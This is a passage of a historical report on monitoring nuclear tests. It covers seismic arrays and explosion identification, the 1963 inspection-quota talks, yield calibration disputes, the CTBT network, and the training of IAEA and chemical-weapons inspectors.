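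Once the traces line up, adding them together partly cancels the independent noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor equal to the square root of the number of seismometers. Twenty seismometers improve it about 4.5 times, and 525 improve it about 23 times. The larger posts that Berkner's panel proposed would have benefited in the same way. Changing the delays points the array at a different part of the world without moving any instruments, and the delays that give the strongest signal show which direction the wave came from.

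Noise that travels across the array as a wave needs different treatment because it is not independent from one seismometer to the next. *A Large Aperture Seismic Array* (Green, 1965) gives wavelengths for such noise that imply a speed of about three kilometres a second along the ground. Delays chosen for a much faster wave put this noise out of step, so it too partly cancels. This works poorly at the lowest frequencies, where a single wavelength of the noise may be longer than a small array.

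British scientists tried a small array in Wyoming and then settled on a design with about 20 seismometers spread over 25 kilometres. They installed four of these arrays in the early 1960s, in Scotland, Canada, Australia and India, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Yellowknife Array*. Britain approached Canada in April 1962, and by the end of that year the Canadian array was in place, with 19 seismometers arranged in a cross. The partners also tested a cluster only one or two kilometres wide nearby, but it performed worse and they abandoned the idea, the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* reports.

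### The big arrays in Montana and Norway

The United States built on a much larger scale. Its Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana had 525 seismometers in boreholes 200 feet deep, arranged in 21 groups of 25 over an area about 200 kilometres across. Green, who worked on the design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, expected the array to be more useful for getting clearer signals from events that were already detectable than for detecting much smaller ones.

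The idea for the seismometer array came from submarine detection. Harry Sonnemann, the engineer who managed the project for ARPA, told Barth (1998) in *Interview of Harry Sonnemann* that he had worked on a large array of underwater microphones off Bermuda. Many seismologists doubted that a technique for sound in water would work in rock, at frequencies about a hundred times lower. The Air Force proposed 21 staffed stations, each with its own tape recorders. Sonnemann rejected this because someone would have had to synchronise a truckload of tapes every day. Instead, each group of seismometers sent its readings over telephone lines to a computer in Billings.

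The Air Force also saw no need for lightning protection. Sonnemann got it installed in one group of 25 seismometers, and the first big thunderstorm destroyed the amplifiers of the other 500. Lightning also repeatedly cut the Canadian array's cables, sometimes disabling it for days.

The Montana array began operating in 1965. Sonnemann, who had fought for the project, recalled 33 years later that it had achieved the expected improvement in signal over noise within weeks, and he agreed with Barth's figure of 27 decibels. That is a factor of about 22, almost exactly the square root of 525, which is about the most that simply adding the signals could deliver. He also remembered that the array could detect events at the main Soviet test site down to about magnitude 4.

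The array cost $10 million, more than Vela had spent on the entire WWSSN. When the Defense Secretary's office asked how many arrays it would take to monitor the world, the answer was 11, for $110 million. Sonnemann remembered that officials set the money aside for a few days, then changed their minds.

Another large array was built in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. The Norwegian and US governments signed an agreement in June 1968, after the Norwegian parliament approved it unanimously and without debate. Even the Socialist People's Party, usually wary of cooperation with the United States, supported it. One clause allowed open sharing of the data. Norwegian engineers reached agreements with 750 landowners and by 1970 had completed 22 groups of seismometers across 110 kilometres.

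Neither array operated at full size for long. In April 1976 ARPA told the Norwegians that it now preferred a worldwide network of single stations and would pay for only a reduced array. Seven of the 22 groups remain and now form part of the test-ban treaty's network, according to NORSAR, the institute that runs them. Ford Aerospace's *Montana large aperture seismic array* records that contractors dismantled the Montana array in the second half of 1978. The Norwegian staff then worked with American scientists on an array only a few kilometres wide to detect events up to 3,000 kilometres away. It opened in 1985, and other countries copied it.

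The arrays had never replaced ordinary stations. Husebye and Bungum (1970) counted around 1,100 conventional stations, which produced about a million records a year, and called the arrays' contribution modest by comparison. They also found that the American and British arrays differed in their instruments, recording methods and interpretation of data, a problem the WWSSN had solved for single stations.

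### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

After detecting an event, analysts try to rule out an explosion, starting with the location. An event far out under the ocean, or in a country with no means of testing, is unlikely to be a secret nuclear test. But seismic waves travel faster through some rocks than others, so a location calculated from arrival times and average speeds can be wrong by many kilometres. Analysts can correct for this if they know the exact time and position of an earlier explosion at the same site. Whitham (1971) found that they generally could not make this correction, because the nuclear powers had not all published the times and positions of suitable tests.

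Analysts can rule out many more events as explosions by their depth. Nobody can drill deep enough to set off a bomb 30 kilometres down, but many earthquakes start there or deeper. To measure depth, analysts look for an echo, made by energy that travels up, reflects off the surface and follows the P-wave to the station. From a source 30 kilometres down, the detour adds about 60 kilometres and the echo arrives about nine seconds after the P-wave, while from a bomb one kilometre down it arrives less than half a second later and blends into the P-wave. A clear late echo therefore points to an earthquake, but the lack of one proves little, because many earthquakes are shallow too.

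The Geneva experts had relied on the direction of first motion, which is also one-sided evidence. Clear downward motion at even a few stations indicates an earthquake, but upward motion at every station might come from an explosion or from an earthquake whose downward motion missed all the stations.

The most useful test compares two measures of size. Seismologists calculate body-wave magnitude (*m*b) from the P-wave, at periods of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (*M*s) from the surface waves, at periods of about 20 seconds. An underground explosion generates weaker surface waves than an earthquake does, according to Scientific American's *Forensic Seismology*. The explosion is small and brief, so it puts little energy into long, slow waves, while an earthquake involves a much larger area of rock, which takes longer to move.

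Two large events with nearly the same P-wave show the difference:

| Event | *m*b | *M*s | *M*s minus *m*b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loma Prieta earthquake, California, 1989 | about 6.5 | about 7.1 | +0.6 |
| Milrow nuclear test, Alaska, 1969 (about one megaton) | about 6.5 | about 5.0 | −1.5 |

The two events were the same size when measured by their P-waves, but their surface-wave magnitudes differed by 2.1. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold change in wave height, so the earthquake's surface waves were about 125 times (10^2.1) larger.

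The gap narrows for small events, which matter most under a complete ban. North Korea's test of May 2009 had a body-wave magnitude of about 4.5 and a surface-wave magnitude of about 3.6, and the difference of −0.9 is close to the values for some earthquakes. The surface waves of small events are also often lost in the noise. Their absence is suspicious if the station would have recorded them from an earthquake of that size, but otherwise the comparison is inconclusive. For this reason, the WWSSN's designers shaped the response of its instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events.

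### Explosions to test the methods

Vela Uniform set off seven nuclear explosions between 1963 and 1971 to supply ground truth for these methods. Shoal, in October 1963, was an explosion of about 12 kilotons in granite in an earthquake-prone part of Nevada, chosen so that seismologists could compare it with earthquakes from the same region. Long Shot, two years later, was an explosion of about 80 kilotons under Amchitka Island in Alaska, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Seismologists using distant stations located it about 20 kilometres from the shaft, because waves travel unusually fast through the cold, sinking plate. They could measure that error because they knew where the explosion had taken place.

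Project Dribble used two explosions in a Mississippi salt dome, Salmon and Sterling, to address the question of muffling, which the Geneva talks had left unresolved. On 22 October 1964 the testers set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton bomb packed tightly into the salt 828 metres down, which left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. On 3 December 1966 they set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton bomb, inside that cavity. Because they had recorded Salmon at many of the same places, they could work out how strong Sterling's signal would have been without the cavity.

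The cavity made the seismic signal about 70 times weaker, a reduction of log 70, or about 1.8 units of magnitude. The Soviet scientist who had argued in 1959 that a cavity would have essentially no effect was wrong. The RAND Corporation's factor of 300 was also too high, at least for this cavity.

A factor of 70 was still large enough to worry a verifier, because in principle it would make a one-kiloton test look like 14 tons of explosive. But a cheat would first have to make a cavity without being noticed. The testers had made theirs with a bomb 14 times as powerful as the one they then muffled, and seismologists had easily recorded the larger bomb. A cheat would have to dig or dissolve the cavity instead, and get rid of the salt or rock. If the volume required grows in proportion to the yield, muffling ten kilotons as well as Sterling was muffled would take a cavity about 100 metres across.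 Sterling was also a single small shot in salt, so it could not show how well the method would work in hard rock or at higher yields.

### What other scientists got from the records

The measurement that helped to identify explosions also showed how the Earth's crust moves. The pattern of upward and downward first motions from an earthquake, recorded around the world, shows which way the fault runs and which way its two sides slipped. Seismologists tried to read these patterns before 1960, but they relied on many kinds of instruments, and about 20 percent of the readings contradicted the rest. According to the National Academies, that share fell to less than 1 percent with the WWSSN's records.

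The shared seismograph records were immediately useful for testing plate tectonics. Along the mid-ocean ridges, where new sea floor forms, fractures cut across the ridge and appear to have shifted its segments sideways. The traditional interpretation implied that the two sides of a fracture were sliding in one direction. A new hypothesis, which treated the fractures as boundaries between spreading plates, predicted the opposite direction. The first ground motions recorded from earthquakes on the fractures showed that the new hypothesis was right. Records of deep earthquakes beneath island chains then indicated that old plates sink into the mantle under their own weight.

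During the 1960s, seismologists began locating three to five times as many earthquakes, with a similar gain in precision. On a map, these earthquakes fell into narrow belts that marked the edges of the tectonic plates. The Defense Department had not bought the seismographs to study plate tectonics, but researchers in that field and verifiers both needed many stations, identical instrument responses and records that anyone could obtain. A closed military network would have given the researchers none of these. Verification benefited too, because the academics who used the records every day were learning how seismic waves travel through the regions that monitors have to understand.

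### Decline and replacement

The network was a scientific success but struggled to keep its funding. It cost less than $1 million a year to run, including an annual visit to each station for calibration and repairs. After 1967 Vela Uniform began to withdraw, and no civilian agency received enough money to take over. The National Science Foundation provided $283,500 a year. By the mid-1970s technicians had not visited three-quarters of the stations for five years, and the quality of the records was declining. A National Academies panel asked for at least $860,000 a year. The Geological Survey, which had by then inherited the network, requested funds two years in a row, but the Interior Department cut the first request and the White House budget office cut the second.

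ARPA still funded seismology, including digital stations installed from 1971 onwards, but the older stations that everybody used went without maintenance. The new instruments were needed because a researcher who wanted to analyse a WWSSN record by computer first had to trace the paper curve by hand, which was slow and inaccurate. But a sponsor interested in new detection methods had little reason to keep paying for routine upkeep.

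The next improvement came from outside arms control. Physicists thought gravitational waves might make the whole Earth ring, and hoped to detect them that way with instruments that recorded extremely slow vibrations. Seismologists realised that such instruments would also reveal much about the Earth's interior, and set up a small global network of them, Project IDA, in the 1970s. In 1983 American universities formed a consortium, the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), and one of its goals was a modern network of 150 stations. The following year IRIS joined the Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation in planning the Global Seismographic Network.

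Installation of the WWSSN's successor began in 1991, partly at old WWSSN sites, and by 2011 the new network had more than 150 stations. The WWSSN closed in 1996. The new network sends out data continuously and free of charge, and its users include earthquake researchers, tsunami warning centres, the CTBTO and the US Air Force. Because it has so many users, it depends less than the WWSSN did on the needs of one military agency.

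## How did rival governments come to accept the measurements?

In early 1963 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Seismologists could not identify every underground event from a distance, so the American government wanted the right to inspect the sites of some of them. The Soviet government offered two or three inspections a year. On 18 February the State Department instructed the American delegation in Geneva to ask for seven (*Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*). *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and the records of the talks support that reading.

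### Three inspections or seven

Soviet leaders did not claim a scientific basis for the number of inspections they would accept. Nikita Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he had agreed to two or three "solely" to reach agreement, in a reply excerpted alongside Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Soviet negotiators had first proposed three inspections in August 1960 and withdrawn the idea in November 1961, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. They returned to nearly the same number a year later, although Vela Uniform had by then changed estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes. The American ambassador, Arthur Dean, asked his Soviet counterpart for evidence that each country's own stations could identify nuclear tests unaided. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Dean recalled being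 told that evidence was unnecessary and would only prolong the discussions.

The American number had at least started from a calculation. In 1960 the United States proposed inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified events, which its officials expected to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By late 1962 Dean was using a ratio of one in five. Soviet scientists had claimed that there were at most 60 unidentified events a year, which gave 12 inspections, while the United States allowed for up to 100, which gave 20. The upper figure was therefore still 20 even though the ratio had fallen from 30 percent to 20 percent, and no seismological result favoured either ratio.

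By February 1963 American officials also disagreed about how many events there were to inspect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) relied on an Air Force estimate of 170 shallow events a year. First motion would identify only 20 of these as earthquakes. Half of the other 150 would show some sign of a natural depth, but the Joint Chiefs refused to drop them from the list. They also refused to exclude remote places such as the Arctic, because that would invite the Soviet Union to test there. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted a figure of about 60, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 and thought intelligence might eliminate half of those, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

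| Basis of the estimate | Suspicious events a year | Inspections at one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, all events not reliably identified | 150 | 30 |
| Same estimate, without events of apparently natural depth | 75 | 15 |
| McNamara | about 60 | 12 |
| Foster | 40–50 | 8–10 |
| Foster, if intelligence eliminated half | 20–25 | 4–5 |

The one-in-five rule could therefore justify anything from four inspections to 30. On 6 February Foster told the director of the CIA that American policy was ten inspections and that six would be acceptable. Twelve days later the number in the instructions was seven, although nobody had learned anything new about Soviet earthquakes.

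Seven inspections looked weak even by the Pentagon's own estimates. McNamara had pointed out that exposing a violation took four steps: the network had to detect the test, officials had to pick it out from other events, the inspected area had to include the test site, and inspectors had to find proof. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith combined estimates of these probabilities and found about a 1-in-100 chance of exposing a violation with five inspections a year. With six inspections and more generous assumptions, the chance was 3 in 100.

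A simplified calculation shows why the chances were so low. Suppose one of 60 suspicious events is a secret test and officials choose six at random to inspect, which gives them a 10 percent chance of choosing the test. If the inspected area includes the site half the time, and inspectors at the right site find proof half the time, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. On the same assumptions, three inspections give 1.25 percent and seven give 2.9 percent. Foster's agency still expected a small quota to deter cheating, because officials would not have chosen at random and a country that needed a series of tests would have run a greater risk of being caught. But it is hard to see how anyone could have concluded from such figures that seven inspections were enough and three were not.

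Colonel Smith, an aide to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the main American aim was to establish the "principle of inspection". Soviet officials worried about spies. Both sides were also bargaining over the number of inspections. Dean told the Soviet negotiator that a quota of two or three inspections a year would amount to one, because the United States could never risk using its last inspection and having none for the rest of the year. The two men later disagreed about how many Dean had offered. Khrushchev believed it was between two and four, and Dean insisted that it was eight to ten.

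Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, used seismology to devise a compromise on inspections. About 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, a remote chain with no important military installations. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* proposed accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that could be used only in the Kuriles. If the two sides counted the quotas over five years, with an annual cap on each, the United States could carry out up to seven inspections in one year. Khrushchev could then have said that he had held to three inspections, even as Kennedy said that he had obtained seven.

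The idea came too late. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, and the governments settled for the treaty that left underground tests legal. Poor seismology had contributed to the failure, because a network that could identify nearly every event would have left much less to inspect. But American scientists had already warned against expecting too much from better data. In 1961 Fisk's technical panel wrote in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2* that technical issues should not control the government's position on a test ban.

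### One magnitude, two yields

After the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the two governments began to dispute how large the tests were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, and the Soviet government denied it. Everyone agreed that the explosions had taken place and were nuclear.

A distant seismograph measures the size of a wave, and seismologists have to convert that into a yield. They use a formula of the form

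*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the body-wave magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* sets how fast magnitude rises with yield. Both have to come from explosions of known yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada, from work published in 1981. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they give *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75, from work published in 1992.

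Suppose that stations around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0. To find the yield, a seismologist subtracts *a*, divides by *b* and raises ten to the result:

| Calibration | Calculation | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57 | about 370 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07 | about 117 kilotons |

The same seismogram can indicate a flagrant violation under the Nevada formula and a legal test under the Semipalatinsk one. An explosion at the limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk would therefore have wrongly reported a violation for every test between those two magnitudes.

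The difference comes from the rock. Khalturin and colleagues describe the Semipalatinsk formula as suitable for shields, the old and stable parts of continents. Nevada lies in a tectonically active region, where seismic waves lose more energy as they travel. Evernden and Marsh (1987) noted that the United States had published enough yields from its own tests to calibrate Nevada accurately. In the mid-1980s Western seismologists had no comparable set of Soviet yields, so they had to estimate the correction for Semipalatinsk indirectly.

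A clue had been available since March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kirgizia (now Kyrgyzstan). Their delegation reported that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion under the conditions of Rainier, the first contained American test. Albert Latter, whose group had worked out the theory of muffled explosions, refused to accept this because the Soviets had given no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet report understandable, given what seismologists later learned about the difference between the two regions. Latter's refusal was also reasonable, because a surprising number from a rival is weak evidence without the records behind it.

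Even with a correct formula, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield at Semipalatinsk by a factor of about 1.36, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 204. Seismologists tried to reduce the error by measuring several kinds of wave. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied 96 Soviet explosions from 1965 to 1988 and combined body-wave magnitudes with two other measures of size. This made the estimates more consistent with each other, but only an explosion of independently known yield could show whether they were all too high or too low.

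### Measuring explosions together

In 1963 the American and Soviet governments failed to agree on whether to put three or seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. In May 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up stations near each country's test site. That July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan at the first American station near the Soviet test site, and two more soon followed.

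Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in 1985 and wanted the United States to join in. Admitting foreign seismologists helped him answer the charge that Soviet secrecy made a ban impossible to check. But when Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the hosts had the American instruments switched off during nuclear explosions. Seismologists could still use the stations to learn how noisy the sites were and how well the local rock carried waves from other events, but they could not directly measure the yields in dispute.

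In September 1987 the two sides used chemical explosives instead. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint explosions in Kazakhstan, two of nine tons and one of 20. The nine-ton explosions had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. The Semipalatinsk formula gives 2.9 for that yield, which is close, even though the formula was derived from explosions thousands of times larger. The 20-ton explosion should have measured about 3.2, but it measured only 2.7 because it blew out through the surface and much of its energy escaped. The scientists could recognise this as a failure of containment because they knew how much explosive was in the hole.

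The governments then measured nuclear explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada for an American explosion on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for a Soviet one on 14 September. The two sides had agreed that each explosion should be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The American team lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb, so its measurement did not depend on distant seismographs. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. The rate at which the cable shortened gave the speed of the shock, from which the team could calculate the yield.

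On-site measurements gave seismologists a known point for checking their formulas. One later estimate from seismic waves put the Semipalatinsk explosion at 112 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives an explosion of that size a magnitude of almost exactly 6.0. From the same magnitude, the Nevada formula would have put the yield of this legal test more than three times as high.

One shared explosion could not calibrate a whole test site, but in 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of a number of past tests. Ringdal (1990) used six of the smaller ones to calibrate a Norwegian array and concluded that the array should be able to detect a Semipalatinsk explosion as small as 0.1 kiloton, given similar rock and noise. All six tests took place in one part of the site, so the result might not have held elsewhere. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*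 (2020) reported that a revised formula fitted the yields Russia had announced in the early 1990s remarkably well.

In September 1990 the US Senate approved the 1974 treaty by 98 to 0, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the largest tests. The joint measurements deserve some of the credit, but the Cold War was also ending and Soviet leaders were opening much else to inspection. A seismologist with the same instruments and formula could not have got near Semipalatinsk in 1980.

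### The Group of Scientific Experts

A slower effort was under way in Geneva. After a meeting of experts there in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Console, who took part in the work for Italy, recounts that they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The multilateral disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976.

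The GSE's members only had to specify a network of stations, a way to exchange the data, and centres to process it. They did not have to decide whether to ban testing or whether anyone had cheated. Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session but soon joined, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

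The group first planned an exchange that 1970s technology could handle. An analyst at each station would read the arrival times and heights of the waves from the record and send these numbers by telex over the network that weather services used. Governments would exchange full recordings only on request, for events of special interest. The telex carried about 80 bits a second, so this saved a great deal of transmission, but other countries had to rely on the local analyst's reading.

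The GSE tested its design three times:

| Test | Dates | Data exchanged | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Mainly numbers read from the records | Experimental centres, in a simple form |
| Second | 1991 | Numbers and full recordings, partly by satellite | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | Continuous real-time data | One prototype centre near Washington |

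Between 30 and 40 countries joined each of the first two tests, which lasted weeks, and more than 50 joined the third. Numbers sent by telex were not enough, so the group moved to full recordings. Dividing the work among four centres gave several governments a stake in it, but the centres could reach different conclusions about the same event and would then have to reconcile them. So in the third test, a single centre collected and analysed the data and sent the results to everyone.

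That centre kept running for five years, and its analysts produced reviewed bulletins covering 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day. Visiting scientists from many countries helped build and run it. Earthquake agencies found that the bulletins markedly improved their own catalogues, so the centre had outside users who would notice mistakes.

For most of the GSE's existence, governments were not negotiating a treaty that could use its network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated on a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980 without reaching a treaty. Negotiations on the present treaty began only in 1994. By then the group had been working for more than 17 years, and it had a tested design and members who had known each other for a long time. Console's photographs show several of the same people at Geneva sessions from the 1970s to the 1990s, and an American member, Donald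 Springer, invited all the experts to a reception at his hotel once a session. This familiarity is hard to measure, but it may have mattered, because delegates who had spent years finding faults in each other's data had less reason to suspect that the network's design favoured one side.

### From the experiments to the treaty's network

The negotiators finished the CTBT in two and a half years. The National Research Council observed that its text is about 50 times as long as that of the 1963 treaty, largely because of verification. The CTBTO in Vienna took over the prototype centre's software in stages until early 2002, and many GSE members joined its staff or represented their governments there.

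Of the 321 stations planned for the treaty's network, 170 are seismic, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. The 16 laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities. In September 2025 the CTBTO reported that 307 were operating, or about 90 percent. The Seismological Society of America compares the 307 with the 321 stations alone, but the percentage is right only if the total includes the laboratories. The stations send 36 gigabytes of data to Vienna every day, more than 10,000 times the daily volume in the GSE's 1991 test.

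North Korea's six declared nuclear explosions since 2006 have been the network's main real test. The stations located all six, and analysts could narrow the location of the first to an area of about 800 square kilometres and later ones to about 100, partly because more stations were operating by then.

The treaty also avoids the 1963 quarrel over annual inspection quotas by setting none. Once it is in force, any member may request an inspection, which at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve. The CTBTO does not rule on violations. Its role in identifying events, according to *Seismology and CTBT Verification*, is to assist states with expert technical advice. Governments accepted common measurements more easily because they kept the right to disagree about what the measurements meant.

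### Ratification and the Chinese test allegation

The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Approval would have required 67 votes if every senator had voted. Opponents argued that a country could hide small tests, an objection that better seismographs could address. They also argued that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing weapons, and improved detection could not resolve that concern.

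The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) covers both the reliability of American weapons and the monitoring of tests. Its committee judged that the completed network could detect and identify explosions down to 0.1 kiloton in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, if nobody tried to muffle them. It did not expect a tester to be able to confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. A second Academies committee reported in 2012, when most of the network was running, that monitoring had improved substantially. It concluded that a tester in those regions would have to keep even a fully muffled explosion below a kiloton to have a good chance of escaping detection by the network.

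Neither report led to another Senate vote. Russia, which had ratified the treaty in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Seismologists' ability to detect Russian tests had not declined. The history gives little support to the idea that good science brings agreement by itself. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that almost no Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, but a comprehensive treaty took more than 20 years longer. The science mattered most when leaders already wanted a treaty, as in the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, because it gave them a system ready to use and reduced the remaining doubts.

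A dispute in 2026 concerned a much smaller event. In February, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used muffling to hide its testing. China denied it. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. Another American official then cited an event of magnitude 2.75, measured at a station in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

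With the Semipalatinsk constants, the yield formula gives about five tons of TNT for magnitude 2.75. If a cavity muffled the explosion as well as in the American experiment of 1966, which weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, the true yield would be nearly 400 tons. Both figures are rough, because the geology at Lop Nor, China's test site, is different and the formula comes from much larger explosions. Both are also below the roughly 500 tons at which the CTBTO says its network can reliably detect a test, so the network's data cannot confirm the American claim or rule it out.

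Governments have long disagreed about how much such small tests matter. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that weapon designers could study most of the important scientific principles in tests below three kilotons, so they wanted any treaty to permit tests too small to detect. The CTBT bans even the tests that its network cannot reliably detect. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces and signs of tunnelling at Lop Nor, but only once the treaty is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

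## How did nuclear, chemical and test-ban inspection get trained people?

Test-ban monitors could hire seismologists from universities, where Vela Uniform funding had expanded the field. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates had no equivalent discipline to hire from. An inspector needs practice with dangerous materials to measure the plutonium in a sealed can or recognise the ingredients of a nerve agent. Most people with that practice work for governments that have made nuclear or chemical weapons or prepared their troops to face them. The inspectorates therefore hired experienced scientists and engineers and relied on those governments to train them with the materials.

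### Safeguards inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its work grew quickly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection. According to *Evolution of a safeguards support program*, the agency's safeguards department had neither the technology for these new duties nor a research programme to develop it.

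Individual governments made up the shortfall. The United States started the first national support programme in 1977, planning to spend $5 million over five years, but allocated more than $20 million in that time. It later gave $6.9 million a year, equal to 10 percent of the safeguards department's own budget, according to *IAEA safeguards and technical support programs; POTAS in the 1990s*. Pepper (2016) puts the American total at more than $220 million over 39 years for about 1,200 tasks, or roughly $180,000 each. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists 24 active national programmes.

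The IAEA asks donors for specific things, such as an instrument or a course. The American programme supports about 13 courses a year, on subjects from measuring nuclear material to communication skills, according to *The United States Support Program*. Britain's programme lends the agency experts and training facilities and analyses samples that inspectors collect, the National Nuclear Laboratory (2020) reports. The agency has no research and development resources of its own, Nuclear Engineering International notes, so it coordinates the programmes and tests what they produce. It gets far more expertise this way than its budget could buy, but the donors choose which requests to meet.

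Almost every inspector since 1980 has learned to measure nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Bob Keepin, a physicist who had spent two years at the IAEA, started a safeguards research programme there in 1966. His group developed instruments for nondestructive assay, which measures nuclear material, usually by its radiation, without altering it or sending a sample to a laboratory. One, a battery-powered detector the size of a briefcase, appeared in 1971 and became standard IAEA equipment. Inspectors needed training to use such instruments, and Los Alamos gave its first course in 1973 (Summerscales, 2026, *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*).

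New inspectors must take a two-week course at Los Alamos within a year of starting work. They measure real plutonium and uranium in the forms they will meet in the field, and some of their teachers developed the instruments. Over 50 years the laboratory ran more than 400 courses for 7,000 people, including over 1,000 IAEA inspectors. It now has 19 teaching staff, who learn about difficulties in the field by talking with trainees while the instruments collect data. Some trainees later join the laboratory's safeguards group.

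The measurements also test trainees' competence. As Bonner, Geist and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses*, trainees measure standards whose composition the laboratory already knows, so an instructor can see how far each result is from the true value. An inspector can check a measurement against a can of well-characterised plutonium, just as a seismologist can check an estimate against an explosion of known yield.

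Two professional societies help keep these people in touch after their training. The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management was founded in the United States in 1958, and the European Safeguards Research and Development Association was founded in 1969. Both hold meetings where inspectors, plant operators and laboratory scientists compare methods. Much of the published record of the American support programme consists of papers for the institute's annual meeting.

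### What Iraq changed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Their measurements were accurate, but they missed Iraq's weapons programme because their training and legal powers equipped them only to check declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at sites it had never declared. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years.

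In 1993 the IAEA's members began a programme called 93+2 to improve the agency's ability to detect undeclared activities. Until then, safeguards had concentrated on measuring and accounting for nuclear material, according to the American Nuclear Society. The programme led to the Additional Protocol, a legal agreement that gives inspectors broader rights in the states that accept it.

Inspectors then needed a different kind of training, in noticing equipment that did not fit a building's declared purpose and taking swipe samples that might contain traces of enriched uranium. The agency also needed analysts who could compare a state's declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and trade records. Britain's support programme now includes help with collecting and analysing open information. Competence at this work is much harder to check, because staging a realistic hidden weapons programme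 takes far more effort than handing a trainee a sample of known plutonium, and nobody knows how many real programmes inspectors have missed.

### Finland's early start in chemistry

Finland began research on verifying chemical disarmament in 1973, twenty years before there was a treaty to verify. Its chemists worked out how to identify chemical warfare agents and published their methods in a series of manuals known as the Blue Books. Several early volumes, listed in VERIFIN's *Blue Book*, cover round-robin tests, in which laboratories in different countries analyse the same samples and compare results. In June 1992 Finland sent one of these volumes, on samples that imitated those from a military facility, to the diplomats negotiating the treaty (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland*, 1992). In 1994 the research project became VERIFIN,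 a permanent institute at the University of Helsinki that gets most of its money from the Finnish foreign ministry.

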